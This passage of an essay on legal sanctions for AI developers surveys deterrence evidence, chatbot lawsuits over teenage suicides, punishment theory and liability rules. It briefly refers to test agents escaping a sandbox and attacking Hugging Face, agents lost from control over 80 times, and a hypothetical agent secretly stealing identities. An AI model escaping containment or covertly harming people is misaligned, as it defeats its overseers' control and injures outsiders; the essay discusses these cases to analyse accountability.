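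The press release had a measurable deterrent effect only where labor unions were strong. Johnson's explanation is that workers with bargaining power can use news of a dangerous workplace nearby to demand better conditions from their own employer.

Research on share prices supports the same conclusion. To estimate reputational loss, economists measure how far a company's market value falls when news of misconduct appears and subtract the fines, damages and cleanup costs it must pay. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that polluting companies' market value fell by about as much as their legal penalties. Investors expected the companies to pay those penalties but did not expect customers to leave. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, reproduced that result and found the same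 in newer data. They also found that average legal penalties had grown in dollars but shrunk relative to the value of the companies paying them.

Companies that mislead their investors fare much worse. Karpoff, Lee and Martin, in *The cost to firms of cooking the books*, examined all 585 companies that the US Securities and Exchange Commission pursued for false financial statements between 1978 and 2002. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company, and the estimated reputational loss was more than 7.5 times as large.

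The difference probably depends on who is harmed. Deceived investors can demand better terms or refuse to lend, while people downstream of a paper mill mostly don't do business with it. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* cites earlier work, including a 1993 study by Karpoff and Lott, that found small and insignificant losses when the harm falls on the public.

AI can harm both a developer's customers and outsiders. A developer may lose customers if its chatbot gives one of them dangerous advice. But if a thief uses the same model to empty a stranger's bank account, the victim has no subscription to cancel. Hugging Face was not involved in the test that led to the attack on it, and its decision not to sue left OpenAI with whatever reputational loss followed. The law has to supply most of the deterrence for harms to outsiders, because the market probably won't.

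### Liability for accidents

Regulators issue fines and press releases, but much of the debate about AI concerns damages. The best evidence on damages comes from fields where accidents are common enough for researchers to count.

One test of deterrence uses car insurance. From the 1970s, a number of American states adopted no-fault insurance, under which each person's own insurer pays for their injuries and the right to sue is limited to serious cases. This lowers the expected cost of driving carelessly. Cohen and Dehejia (2004), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, compared states from 1970 to 1998 and found that road deaths rose where no-fault laws reduced drivers' liability. This supports the view that liability deters even ordinary drivers, who might need little extra reason for care because they also risk their own lives. But the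 states that chose no-fault may have differed in other ways that affected road deaths, and other researchers using state data have found smaller effects or none.

The evidence from medicine is less encouraging. In *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (JAMA, 2020), Mello, Frakes and colleagues reviewed 37 studies of whether doctors and hospitals provide better care when they face a greater risk of malpractice suits. Most found no association between that risk and the quality of care. The review covered patient outcomes such as deaths and injuries during childbirth.

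Some features of malpractice law would weaken deterrence in any field. Most doctors carry insurance, and their premiums usually depend more on specialty and location than on their own record, so a careless doctor pays little more than a careful one. Many injured patients never sue, and some who sue were not harmed by negligence. The studies mostly compare stronger with weaker liability, so they can't show what would happen if doctors faced none.

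Whether AI developers respond to liability more like drivers or doctors depends on how the law is set up. If insurers charged every developer the same premium regardless of its safety record, the malpractice result would be the better guide. If developers paid a large share of damages themselves, or if their premiums depended on their testing practices, liability would be more likely to change their decisions.

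### What AI companies changed after legal action

The clearest examples of AI companies changing their products after lawsuits involve chatbots and minors. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose users talk with invented characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Two families in Texas sued that December, and within days the company announced a separate model for teenagers. On 29 October 2025 it announced that by 25 November it would stop letting anyone under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its characters.

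OpenAI moved faster. On 26 August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT before taking his own life, sued the company. A week later OpenAI announced that it would release parental controls within a month, and it did so on 29 September. In January 2026 it began using software that estimates whether an account belongs to a minor, so it can apply stricter settings.

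These dates fit the theory that liability makes companies more careful. They fit several other explanations as well, because a great deal happened at once:

- On 11 September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Character.AI, to explain how they protected children who used their chatbots.
- Parents, including Garcia and Adam Raine's father, testified before a Senate committee on 16 September.
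- On 13 October California enacted a law requiring safeguards in companion chatbots, including for conversations about suicide.

Character.AI cited news reports and questions from regulators when it announced its ban on open-ended chat. In August 2025 Reuters published internal Meta guidelines that had allowed the company's chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, and a senator opened an inquiry. Within about two weeks, without waiting for a court ruling, Meta said it was training its chatbots to avoid such conversations with teenagers, which suggests that publicity and political pressure can be enough to make a company respond.

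Companies also fix problems for their own reasons. In early July 2026, before anyone outside knew about the test, OpenAI fixed the security weaknesses that it had found. If a victim had sued on 4 July, the same repairs would have looked like a response to the lawsuit.

A better test would compare companies that faced a new legal risk with similar companies that did not, as Johnson did with workplaces on either side of the cutoff. Court rulings might help, because they change expected liability more than they change publicity. For example, in May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed. A change followed five months later, but three other pressures came in between, so this one case is very weak evidence that the ruling caused it. The companies are also too few, and watch one another too closely, to provide a proper control group.

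Even if the lawsuits caused the changes, the changes may not have reduced harm to teenagers. Parental controls help only when a parent and a teenager link their accounts, and an age limit helps only if the company can tell how old its users are. The four-county probation trial showed that people can comply with what officials measure while the outcome that matters stays the same.

### How frontier AI differs

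Frontier developers resemble the paper mills in that they have managers and lawyers who can learn from a penalty imposed on a competitor. The industry is so small that every developer would hear about a major fine on the day it was announced, so a regulator might influence all of them with very few cases if the penalty was credible.

The comparison is much weaker for catastrophes. A mill could break its limit in any month, and both the mill and its regulator would know. Managers could learn from 423 violations and 24 fines, and those who wanted to comply knew exactly which number to reduce. A developer deciding how much to spend on preventing a disaster has no such record to learn from.

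A developer can also mistake luck for safety. Suppose that each of ten releases without the safeguard from the earlier example has a 4% chance of causing the $2 billion harm. The developer would have about a 66% chance of avoiding that harm in all ten. With the safeguard, the figure would be about 90%. After ten quiet releases, an executive could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the safeguard was unnecessary, and no court or competitor would have had reason to disagree. Liability that begins only after a disaster can't correct this belief in time. Penalties for poor containment or unreported near misses would give developers earlier feedback, if regulators can find the violations.

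Competition can raise the cost of a safeguard. Suppose that installing the $50 million safeguard also delays the release by a month, and that the developer loses customers worth $100 million in profit to a rival. The safeguard now costs the developer $150 million, far more than it saves in expected liability. To make it worthwhile, the award after a harm would have to rise from $8 billion to more than $20 billion, even though the harm is no larger.

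Most of that extra $100 million goes from the developer to its rival, so it isn't a cost to society. A sanction equal to the expected harm is therefore too small when speed decides who wins the customers. The mill study can't be used to estimate how much larger the sanction should be, because a mill that cleaned up its wastewater did not lose its market to a faster one. A rule that delayed every developer by a month would remove much of the problem, because customers would have no faster rival to choose. It would work less well if some rivals operated in countries where it did not apply.

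## Deterrence compared with blame as the reason to punish

If a study proved that fines do not change how AI developers behave, anyone who values sanctions only as deterrents would have no reason to fine them, but someone who believes that a reckless company deserves punishment would still have one.

Rawls (1955), in *Two Concepts of Rules*, gave simple statements of two views about what justifies punishment. The retributive view is that wrongdoers should suffer in proportion to their wrongdoing, and that it is better if they do, whatever the consequences. The utilitarian view is that only the future effects of a punishment can justify it. The effect that matters here is deterrence, though punishment can also reform offenders or physically stop them from doing more harm.

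### Deserving punishment

The most famous retributive argument comes from Immanuel Kant, the 18th-century German philosopher. Kant imagined the people of an island agreeing to dissolve their society and scatter across the world. Before leaving, they would have to execute the last murderer in their prison. Nobody would remain to be deterred, so the only reason for the execution is the murderer's guilt. Kant also refused to let officials adjust punishment for the public good. In a passage reprinted in Harper's *Kant on the Price of Justice Foregone* (2007), he rejects the saying that one man should die so that the whole people does not perish.

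In *Is Kant a Retributivist?*, Tunick (1996) argues that readers who consider only Kant's island example misunderstand him. In lectures on ethics, Kant said that governments punish to prevent crimes, not because someone has committed one. He also thought it absurd for the law to threaten execution to stop a man from pushing another off a life raft to save his own life. The man acts wrongly, but he expects to die anyway if he obeys. On Tunick's reading, Kant wanted the state to have a system of punishment partly because it deters. Tunick acknowledges that another Kant scholar, Samuel Fleischacker, reads the raft passage differently.

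Michael Moore, an American legal philosopher, holds a view usually attributed to Kant, that desert alone justifies punishment even if nobody benefits. Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, draws on Moore for a test of who deserves punishment. The offender must have intended the harm, been recklessly indifferent to it or been grossly negligent. Ordinary negligence is not enough, so by this test a developer could lose a lawsuit over carelessness without deserving punishment.

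The main objection to retributivism is that it treats suffering as a good. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called it "a mysterious piece of moral alchemy" in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), because it turns two evils, wickedness and suffering, into something good. Gardner (2008), in *H.L.A. Hart's Punishment and Responsibility*, explains that Hart counted the suffering of even the guiltiest offender as an evil that only preventing future wrongs could outweigh. Retributivism is also hard to apply to companies, because they cannot feel anything. A retributivist must either find people in the company who deserve to suffer or explain how else a company can get what it deserves.

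### Condemning the conduct

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that punishment differs from a parking ticket because it expresses condemnation. *Punishment as Language*, an article by Igor Primoratz, separates two parts of punishment on this account, the hard treatment and the message it conveys. Prison conveys that message to a person. A company cannot go to prison, but a court can still condemn it, and the public can understand the condemnation.

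Feinberg thought that by condemning an offender, the state disowns the act, refuses to accept it silently, confirms that the law is in force, and clears other people who might have been under suspicion. None of these effects depends on whether the offender feels pain.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Permissibility of Punishment* explains that the state intends punishment to be a burden. Taxes also burden people, but the state would be glad to raise the money without burdening them. Damages equal to the harm are closer to a tax than to punishment, which is why Cooter could call strict liability a price.

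*The Expressive Theory*, Pomona College's lecture notes on Feinberg, explains why people tolerate strict liability when the penalty is a fine but not when it is imprisonment. A fine can be a price that a person owes without being at fault, but imprisonment expresses condemnation, and condemning a blameless person is a false accusation. Slabe relies on the same idea to oppose strict criminal liability for AI companies. In Slabe's view, convicting a company that was ready to prove it had done everything right would weaken the condemnation that is the point of a conviction.

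Feinberg also wanted to expose governments that punish people under another name to avoid the legal protections that punishment requires. An $8 billion civil award for a $2 billion harm invites that suspicion. An economist may regard the extra $6 billion as a correction for harms that nobody traced, but customers and newspapers will probably see it as condemnation of the company. If they do, the company has a good argument that the court should have to find serious fault before imposing it.

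### Settling accounts between two parties

Most legal claims against AI companies are civil, and theorists who reject deterrence as the basis for civil claims rarely talk about punishment. They focus on what the person who caused a loss owes the person who suffered it.

Ernest Weinrib and Jules Coleman are the best-known defenders of corrective justice, the view that private law exists to repair wrongs. In *The Idea of Private Law* (1995), Weinrib argues that the defendant's duty to pay and the victim's right to the money arise from a single wrong between them, so in his view a judge who sets the award to influence other companies pursues a goal unrelated to either party. Coleman, in *Risks and Wrongs* (1992), puts more weight on the loss and holds that people have a duty to repair the wrongful losses they are responsible for.

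Both raise an objection that economists find awkward. If damages exist to deter, it is odd that they go to the victim and not to the state or whoever would spend them best. Economists answer that victims who expect payment are more likely to sue. That may be true, but it makes the victim sound like an informer collecting a reward, whereas most injured people think the company owes them something.

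John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky defend a related view, civil recourse, in *Recognizing Wrongs* (2020). They argue that tort law gives victims the power to hold wrongdoers to account in court and lets each victim decide whether to use it. On this view, nothing was wrong with Hugging Face's decision not to sue OpenAI. It had a possible claim but preferred to ask for computing power. That decision weakened deterrence, however, because it showed other developers that a victim may choose not to sue.

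Corrective justice and civil recourse explain well why damages should normally equal the loss. They are much less useful when nobody can identify the victim or the company, or when an activity puts millions of people at slight risk but has not yet hurt any of them. They also fit negligence better than strict liability, because it is hard to say what wrong a careful company has done.

### Hart's division of the question

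Hart thought philosophers had been treating answers to separate questions as rivals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* lists the questions as what justifies having a system of punishment, who may be punished, and how much punishment they should receive. Hart thought preventing future wrongs justified having the system. He sided with the retributivists on who may be punished, and limited punishment to people who broke the law and had no excuse.

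Hart did not think that deterrence alone could support this limit. Jeremy Bentham had argued that it could, because a threat cannot influence people who act by accident or do not understand what they are doing, so punishing them is pointless. Hart called this a "spectacular non sequitur" because punishing them may still influence others. According to lecture notes on Hart from Pomona College, people who know that no excuse will be accepted have a reason to be more careful. An AI company, for example, could not hope to escape punishment by producing an impressive safety policy that its engineers ignored. Deterrence can therefore favor punishing people who had a good excuse. Hart's reason for sparing them was that, in fairness, people should have a real opportunity to avoid punishment by choosing to obey.

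According to Gardner, Hart accepted that in extreme cases officials might be right to punish an innocent person. But they would be sacrificing something different in kind from the benefit they gained, and should regret it, unlike a shopper who gives up a small pot of yogurt for a larger one. Officials who fear a catastrophe from frontier AI may feel entitled to punish a company whether or not it was at fault. On Hart's view they might sometimes be right, but they would have to admit they were doing an injustice.

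This kind of fairness probably protects a company less than it does a person. Hart valued the opportunity to avoid punishment because it lets individuals plan their own lives, and a company has no life to plan. Fairness should still protect the executives and engineers whom a prosecutor might charge along with the company.

### Four cases

The theories agree about a company that knowingly hides a danger and injures someone as a result. They disagree about these four.

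| Case | Deterrence | Desert or condemnation | Private law theories |
|---|---|---|---|
| A careful developer's model does harm that nobody could foresee | Payment for the harm may be useful | No punishment | Usually no claim, because there was no wrong |
| A reckless developer's model happens to harm no one | A penalty, if payment after a harm would not be enough | Punishment | No claim, because there is no victim |
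| A court multiplies an award because other companies escaped detection | The larger award may be necessary | No more than this company deserves | No more than this victim lost |
| No sanction could influence a guilty company | Punishment only if others will take notice | Punishment | The victim can still claim |

Suppose a developer tests a model as thoroughly as anyone knows how and it still causes a $2 billion harm. Strict liability can't lead the developer to take a precaution that nobody knew about, but it can give developers a reason to fund research into unknown dangers and to count such harms when deciding how many powerful models to release. The argument for making the careful company pay is therefore stronger the more of these dangers further research would uncover. Convicting the company would be unjustified either way, and Hart would reject it as firmly as Moore would.

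Suppose the developer from earlier sections, which saves $50 million by omitting a safeguard and runs a 4% risk of the same harm, is lucky and causes none. Retributivists disagree about how much luck matters. Moore thinks that causing harm adds to what a wrongdoer deserves, while Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan think that only the choice counts, but all three would consider the developer blameworthy. An economist might leave it unpunished if developers that cause harm pay enough, since the prospect of paying should already have influenced its choice. That reasoning fails if the developer could never pay the full amount, or if a run of safe releases convinces it that the safeguard is unnecessary.

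According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), OpenAI told California that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though these were not 80 confirmed attacks on outsiders. Where nobody was hurt, only the state has a reason to act, and an argument in Feinberg's *Unswept Debris from the Hart-Devlin Debate* bears on how it should do so. Courts punish a more blameworthy offender more heavily than a less blameworthy one who did the same harm, which makes no sense if the law's only aim is to prevent harm. One reply is that a reckless company is also more dangerous, so the heavier sentence does prevent harm. That seems right for most companies, but it fails for one that was reckless once and has since replaced everyone responsible.

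The multiplied award makes one company pay $8 billion for a $2 billion harm, although other companies may have caused the three in four harms that went uncompensated. Kant's objection to sacrificing one man for the people applies directly, and Weinrib would add that the victim has no right to the other $6 billion. An economist would reply that every company faced the same publicly known odds when it released its model, and that this one had a three-in-four chance of paying nothing. But the odds may differ, because a company that keeps good records and cooperates with investigators is easier to trace. A uniform multiplier would therefore fall hardest on the more honest companies.

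If the same company had caused the untraced harms, it would not be paying for its rivals' acts, but it would still be paying for acts that nobody had proved it committed.

Competition could produce a company that no sanction can influence. A developer might expect to go bankrupt if a rival releases a better model first. A fine that would bankrupt it is no worse than what it already fears, so it is in much the same position as the man on Kant's raft. Moore would punish it anyway. An economist would do so only if the punishment were likely to deter other, less desperate companies. Concluding that punishing this company must be useless because the threat failed would repeat Bentham's mistake. If every developer is equally desperate, though, threats will not work on any of them, and the state has to stop the conduct directly, for instance with an injunction that an outside supervisor enforces.

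### Whether deterrence permits punishing the innocent

The standard objection to deterrence is that it would sometimes justify punishing someone known to be innocent. Rawls quotes a version by the British philosopher E. F. Carritt, in which a cruel crime has become common, the police cannot catch any of the criminals, and hanging an innocent man whom everyone thinks guilty might deter others.

Rawls replied that Carritt had not said who would decide on the hanging, or under what rules. Deterrence has to justify an institution, so Rawls described the one that Carritt's example would need and named it "telishment". During a wave of crime, senior judges, consulting the police chief, a minister and a committee of legislators, could arrange the trial and conviction of an innocent person. The institution would depend on systematic deception, and it is hard to see who could check the officials.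 Citizens would not know whether a convicted person had done anything, or whether they might be next. Punishment works like a price system, and it cannot guide people's choices if it falls on them at random. Rawls concluded that such an institution was very unlikely to benefit society.

The example of the $50 million safeguard supports this for companies. If the law requires the safeguard and inspectors catch one violation in four, a $240 million penalty costs violators $60 million on average. If the state also penalized one in ten of the developers that complied, they would pay $24 million on average. Complying would then reduce a developer's expected penalties by only $36 million, less than the safeguard costs, so a developer minimizing its costs would leave it out. Deceiving the public would not help, because developers know whether they complied.

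This only partly answers the objection. Rawls shows that an institution for framing innocent people would be a bad one, but deterrence might still be a reason for an open rule that sanctions some blameless people, as strict liability does. Strict liability isn't telishment, because nobody pretends that the company was guilty, and a developer can take the rule into account before it releases a model. Convicting a careful developer to calm the public after an accident would be much closer to telishment. So would imposing a heavy penalty under a rule that officials announced only after the harm, since Rawls's definition of punishment requires the law to have existed before the offense.

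Even when a company is guilty, innocent people usually bear part of the sanction. Slabe defends corporate convictions by arguing that they reach the shareholders whose money is at risk and the officers whose careers depend on the company. The effect on shareholders is not very troubling, because they chose to invest, would have kept the profits from any risk that paid off, and can lose no more than they put in. Employees who lose their jobs over a decision they had no say in have a better complaint, and perhaps the beneficiaries of a charity do too. The defendants in California's suit include the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and any penalty it pays is money it can't give away.

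One answer to the objection that fining a company hurts its shareholders comes from the Pomona notes on Feinberg. A prisoner's family suffers too, but the state is not punishing them, because it does not condemn them. This answer works well if the point of punishment is to condemn the company, since the shareholders' loss is then a side effect. It works less well for deterrence, because a fine influences managers largely by costing the owners money. *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Abbott and Sarch, 2019) lists such spillover among the retributive challenges to punishing AI systems themselves, and it is just as much a challenge to punishing companies. The law can reduce the spillover by sanctioning whoever made the decision, but can't eliminate it while companies pay the fines.

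### Replies from welfare and from public trust

In *Fairness versus Welfare* (2002), Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell make the most direct case against using blame as the reason to punish. They argue that the law should be judged only by its effect on people's well-being, and that giving fairness any independent weight can leave everybody worse off.

The multiplied award can illustrate their point. Suppose there are ten AI companies, each as likely to be harmed by the others' models as to cause harm with its own. If courts award only the victim's loss, and do so in one case in four, no company buys the safeguard, and each bears an average of $80 million in harm. If courts award $8 billion, every company buys it, and each pays $50 million for the safeguard and bears an average of $20 million in remaining harm. The awards only move money within the group, so each company is on average $10 million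 better off under the multiplied award, even though it seems unfair to whichever company has to pay it.

The companies in this example share the risk evenly, but in reality most victims of AI will never train a model. When the victims are outsiders, the larger award costs each developer an extra $50 million and saves the outsiders $60 million. Society still gains, but no longer with everyone's consent. The developers could call this unfair, and the outsiders could answer that without the larger award they bear the losses from every untraced harm, through no fault of their own. Both sides therefore have a fairness argument, and accepting the objection to the multiplier would protect the company that pays at the expense of uncompensated victims.

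Kaplow and Shavell think people hold ordinary beliefs about fairness because those beliefs are usually good guides to welfare. They also think that if unfair punishment upsets people, their distress counts as a loss like any other. Someone who thinks punishment must be deserved would object that punishing an innocent company would be wrong even if nobody minded.

In *The Utility of Desert* (1997), the legal scholar Paul Robinson and the psychologist John Darley argued that most people obey the law less from fear of punishment than because they respect it and care what others think of them. If courts punish people whom the public considers blameless, or excuse people whom it considers guilty, a conviction carries less disgrace, and witnesses and jurors may become less willing to cooperate. A legislator who cared only about preventing crime would therefore have a reason to follow ordinary ideas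 of what people deserve.

The argument probably applies less strongly to AI companies than to people. The share-price studies in the previous section found that polluters lost almost nothing beyond their legal penalties, so disgrace alone may not cost a developer much when its victims are outsiders. Disgrace could matter more to employees, who are hard to replace and may not want to work for a convicted company. Danaher also reports that critics of Robinson's work think intuitions about punishment vary between cultures and can change, in which case the law could shape public opinion as well as follow it.

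The weakness of this defense of desert is that it relies on what the public thinks a company deserves, and the public can be wrong. After a disaster, people might be satisfied only by the punishment of someone who had done nothing blameworthy. A legislator guided by public trust alone would have some reason to impose that punishment, which Moore's kind of desert would not allow.

### OpenAI's complaint about being singled out

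In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and the company's testing practices. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, objected that the suit seems to single the company out for a challenge every major AI lab has identified. Bonta maintains that innovation must follow the law "no matter the product or the company", Khaleej Times reports.

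OpenAI's objection has some factual support. Slabe notes that after the July incident, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and disclosed three intrusions it had not noticed before, and that Meta made a similar disclosure in August.

If the aim is deterrence, it can be sensible to bring a case against only one company. A case against OpenAI costs the state far less than cases against every developer, and the others would probably learn from it, as the paper mills did from one another's fines.

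The lesson other developers learn depends on why they think the state chose OpenAI. If they think it was because OpenAI ignored warnings, they will pay more attention to their own warnings. But OpenAI itself reported the 80 incidents in the complaint. Ramakrishnan warns that possible liability discourages developers from investigating their models' risks and disclosing what they find, and a rival could reasonably conclude that the company with the most candid reports gets sued first. The case against OpenAI would then deter disclosure as well as bad testing.

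If the reason to punish is blame rather than deterrence, equally guilty companies should be treated equally, so OpenAI's complaint depends on whether the companies it compares itself to were equally guilty. No other company has disclosed an attack by some 700 agents after an internal alarm. But the details of the Anthropic and Meta incidents might show that those companies were similarly careless and had better luck. A retributivist who thinks luck is irrelevant would then want all three companies held responsible.

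A retributivist could still punish OpenAI, however. A driver caught speeding is no less guilty because others were speeding too. The injustice is that the others got away, so the remedy is to pursue them. Kant considered a similar case, in which a murder had so many accomplices that executing them all would leave the state without subjects. According to Tunick, Kant thought the sovereign could then choose a lesser sentence. Kant did not suggest executing one accomplice as an example. If every major lab turned out to be guilty and the full penalty would ruin the industry, the equivalent would be a smaller penalty for each lab.

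In its complaint, California asks for up to $2,500 per violation, the return of any money gained unlawfully, and orders for OpenAI to change its practices. The penalty would be for OpenAI's own conduct, so its objection is much weaker than it would be if California wanted it to pay extra for what other labs did.

On Feinberg's account, punishing one party tends to clear the others, so a judgment against OpenAI alone could give the impression that the rest of the industry tests its models safely. The state could avoid this by opening comparable investigations of other companies, or by seeking the same court-ordered standards for all of them. According to Sostav, a Russian trade news site, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX together a few days before California filed, asking for a halt to further AI development.

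OpenAI's defense is also risky. If every major lab had identified the problem before July, the attack was foreseeable, and OpenAI's precautions are harder to call adequate. If the labs identified it only afterward, as Anthropic's late discovery of its own intrusions suggests, OpenAI looks less blameworthy, but so do its competitors, and suing only the company whose agents did the most damage is less unfair.

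### When nobody fits the blame

In some future cases, there may be a lot of harm and nobody who deserves punishment for it, which Danaher calls the retribution gap. People who suffer harm look for someone to blame, and experiments by Darley and the psychologist Kevin Carlsmith suggest that they set punishments according to blameworthiness even when they say they favor deterrence. As machines act more independently, they will cause more of the harm. But a machine probably lacks the kind of mind needed to deserve blame, and its makers may neither have intended the harm nor recklessly ignored it. Even if the makers deserve some blame, they work in large teams, so each person's share may be tiny compared with the damage.

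Compensation is an easier problem than blame. Danaher points out that strict liability, rules making one party answer for another, or a public insurance fund can all ensure that victims receive money. None of them provides a culprit. Blaming companies may not satisfy people either, since after the 2008 financial crisis the public wanted individual bankers punished, not only their banks.

A strict retributivist could deny that there is any gap, because nobody who deserves punishment is escaping it. Danaher accepts this point about desert but worries about what frustrated people will do. They may blame the wrong person or lose faith in the law, or companies may design machines that seem human enough to take the blame. Danaher's example of the first danger is Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general executed after the Second World War for crimes committed by troops he had, by some accounts, lost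 contact with. Holding senior managers answerable for everything their AI systems do could repeat that injustice.

Kraaijeveld (2020), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, responds that the intuitions behind the retribution gap do not justify punishment when nobody is clearly to blame. If so, the gap is a problem of managing public anger, and legislators should not widen the definition of guilt to fill it. Danaher thinks the gap gives an opening to people who would rather base the law on reducing harm, because the public may be more willing to listen to them when there is nobody to punish.

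The July 2026 incident probably doesn't belong in the gap, because people at OpenAI made choices that can be judged. They disabled the models' safeguards, built the sandbox and decided to continue after receiving an alarm. It is debatable whether any of these choices was grossly negligent. Each published incident also makes Danaher's claim that makers cannot foresee what their systems will do less convincing, since no developer can now call an escape from a test environment unimaginable.

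Scapegoating is still a danger even when someone is really at fault. The staff who were on call on 27 June are much easier to identify than everyone who decided how quickly to test the prototype, how much to spend on containing it and who would watch it. A company under pressure to name a culprit has a strong incentive to blame the person who took the call.

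## Choosing whether fault must be proved

Unless the law requires proof of fault, a court does not have to decide whether the person who took the call on 27 June made a mistake. Legislators and judges can choose among at least five rules. The table lists them from the easiest to the hardest for whoever brings the case.

| Rule | What the claimant or prosecutor must prove | How the company can escape |
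|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | The company's system caused the harm | Only by disputing the harm or its cause |
| Negligence presumed from a malfunction | The system plainly misbehaved and caused the harm | By persuading the court that it took reasonable care |
| Failure-to-prevent offense | Beyond reasonable doubt, the system caused serious harm | By proving that it took reasonable precautions |
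| Ordinary negligence | The company was careless, and its carelessness caused the harm | By defeating the proof on either point |
| Recklessness or intent | Someone whose mind counts as the company's ignored a known danger or meant the harm | By raising enough doubt about what that person knew or wanted |

Liability rules that are harder for claimants to meet generally lower the chance that a company pays after causing harm, which weakens deterrence, but they also lower the chance that a blameless company pays.

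### Strict liability

Under strict liability, the claimant does not have to prove anything about the developer's tests or safeguards. Weil (2025) argues in *The Case for AI Liability* that this suits a technology whose dangers experts dispute. A regulator has to settle the dispute before writing a safety rule, while a court awarding damages needs to know only what harm occurred. The developer, which knows its systems better than any regulator, then decides which precautions are worth taking.

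American courts also use the term "strict liability" for defective products, often misleadingly. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that the rules on product design and warnings have drifted toward negligence, because a claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design existed or that the maker failed to warn adequately. Courts apply a truly strict rule to manufacturing defects, such as a cracked brake line in one car out of a thousand. A model's bad behavior is rarely a defect of this kind, since the same flaw usually exists in every copy.

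In July 2026 a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology published a truly strict rule for American states to adopt, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026). This model bill would classify the development, training and release of a frontier model as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting. A developer would have to pay for any catastrophic harm its model caused, and could not defend itself by arguing that the model had acted on its own. A harm would be catastrophic if it involved any of the following:

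- at least 100 deaths;
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- more than $1 billion in property damage.

Deaths, injuries and property damage over any 12 months could be added together. The rule would cover only developers that used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in a training run and whose models could perform tasks in at least two areas of human thinking and could cause a catastrophe. Each state could change the 10²⁶ figure. Operators, cloud providers, users and universities would be exempt unless a developer controlled them. If several developers contributed to a model, a victim could collect the full amount from any of them, and the developers would then divide the bill according to how much each contributed to the harm.

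A developer that published a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run and modify it, would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes in the five years after publication, including those caused by modified versions. Victims would have six years to sue from when they discovered the injury or should have discovered it. A state attorney general could also seek civil penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no limit if the harm involved critical infrastructure.

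Under these thresholds, the attack on Hugging Face would almost certainly not count as catastrophic, and neither would $900 million of property damage. Those victims would have to rely on existing law, which the bill preserves. Even when the harm was large enough, claimants would find that difficult to prove. A family that lost one person to a chatbot's advice would apparently have to show that the developer's models had caused at least 99 other deaths within a year, and might depend on the developer for the records.

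A Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design sets no minimum harm. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent secretly steals people's identities. The developer would have to pay if the victims showed that a person who did the same thing would be liable, and that neither the user nor any company that had adapted the model intended the theft or could reasonably have foreseen it. Some wrongs depend on a state of mind. If a jury would infer that state of mind from a person's conduct, it could presume the agent had it too, unless the developer showed otherwise.

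Strict liability is easiest to reconcile with blame when the payment only covers the loss, because the court does not accuse the company of anything. Slabe would also accept strict liability for minor regulatory breaches, such as missing a reporting deadline or skipping a required audit.

### Negligence presumed from a malfunction

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) gives as one argument for the model bill that victims cannot prove fault because they cannot see the important safety decisions, which are made inside a few companies. That is a good reason not to make victims prove fault, but a court can still let a company defend itself by showing it was careful.

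Ramakrishnan proposes a malfunction doctrine in negligence law. The claimant would have to show that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way and caused the injury. In the milder version, the jury could then find the company negligent without further evidence of carelessness. In the stronger version, the jury would have to find negligence unless the company showed that it had probably taken reasonable care. The milder version would be a fairly small change, because courts already let juries infer fault from accidents that usually result from carelessness.

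Much depends on what counts as a malfunction. Ramakrishnan suggests several possible tests: whether the behavior would be a crime or deliberate wrong if a person did it, whether it violates a clear public expectation of safety, or whether it contradicts the developer's own specific intentions. A chatbot that urges a user to commit suicide would be malfunctioning under all of them. A chatbot that answers a lawyer's research questions about suicide probably would not be, even if the lawyer later used the answers to die. A medical chatbot malfunctions if it invents an obvious falsehood, but not whenever a plausible diagnosis turns out to be wrong.

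The doctrine would help victims of misuse less. A model that helps everyone send email faster also helps someone spreading malware send it faster, even though nothing has gone wrong with the model. These victims would therefore often have to prove negligence in the ordinary way.

The July attack is a much clearer malfunction, and the doctrine would apply even though OpenAI had not released its prototype. But the doctrine alone would not solve the problem of purely financial loss. In an example close to the Hugging Face case, Ramakrishnan imagines a model that repeatedly enters a company's database and damages nothing, but forces the company to spend heavily on understanding the threat and protecting itself. Computer-crime law might forbid this if a person did it, but the company currently has no claim in tort. Ramakrishnan suggests that courts could borrow from criminal law and require developers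 to take care not to release agents that do such things. To help Hugging Face, that duty would also have to cover unreleased models.

A presumption can also reduce how much a trial reveals about a company's conduct. When claimants have to prove carelessness, their lawyers look for internal warnings and rushed decisions, which can damage the company's reputation and alert regulators. If proving a malfunction is enough, they have less reason to look. Ramakrishnan acknowledges this drawback but expects claimants to keep looking, because evidence of bad conduct can increase an award. Adam Raine's parents, for example, alleged that OpenAI had squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. Ramakrishnan also thinks it would be unfair to make an injured person with a strong case pay for an investigation that mainly benefits the public.

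The stronger version is probably better for deterrence, because the company has the evidence and loses if it cannot produce enough. A careful company with poor records may have to pay, but that is a modest injustice when the sanction is compensation, and the company can avoid it by keeping better records.

### A failure-to-prevent offense

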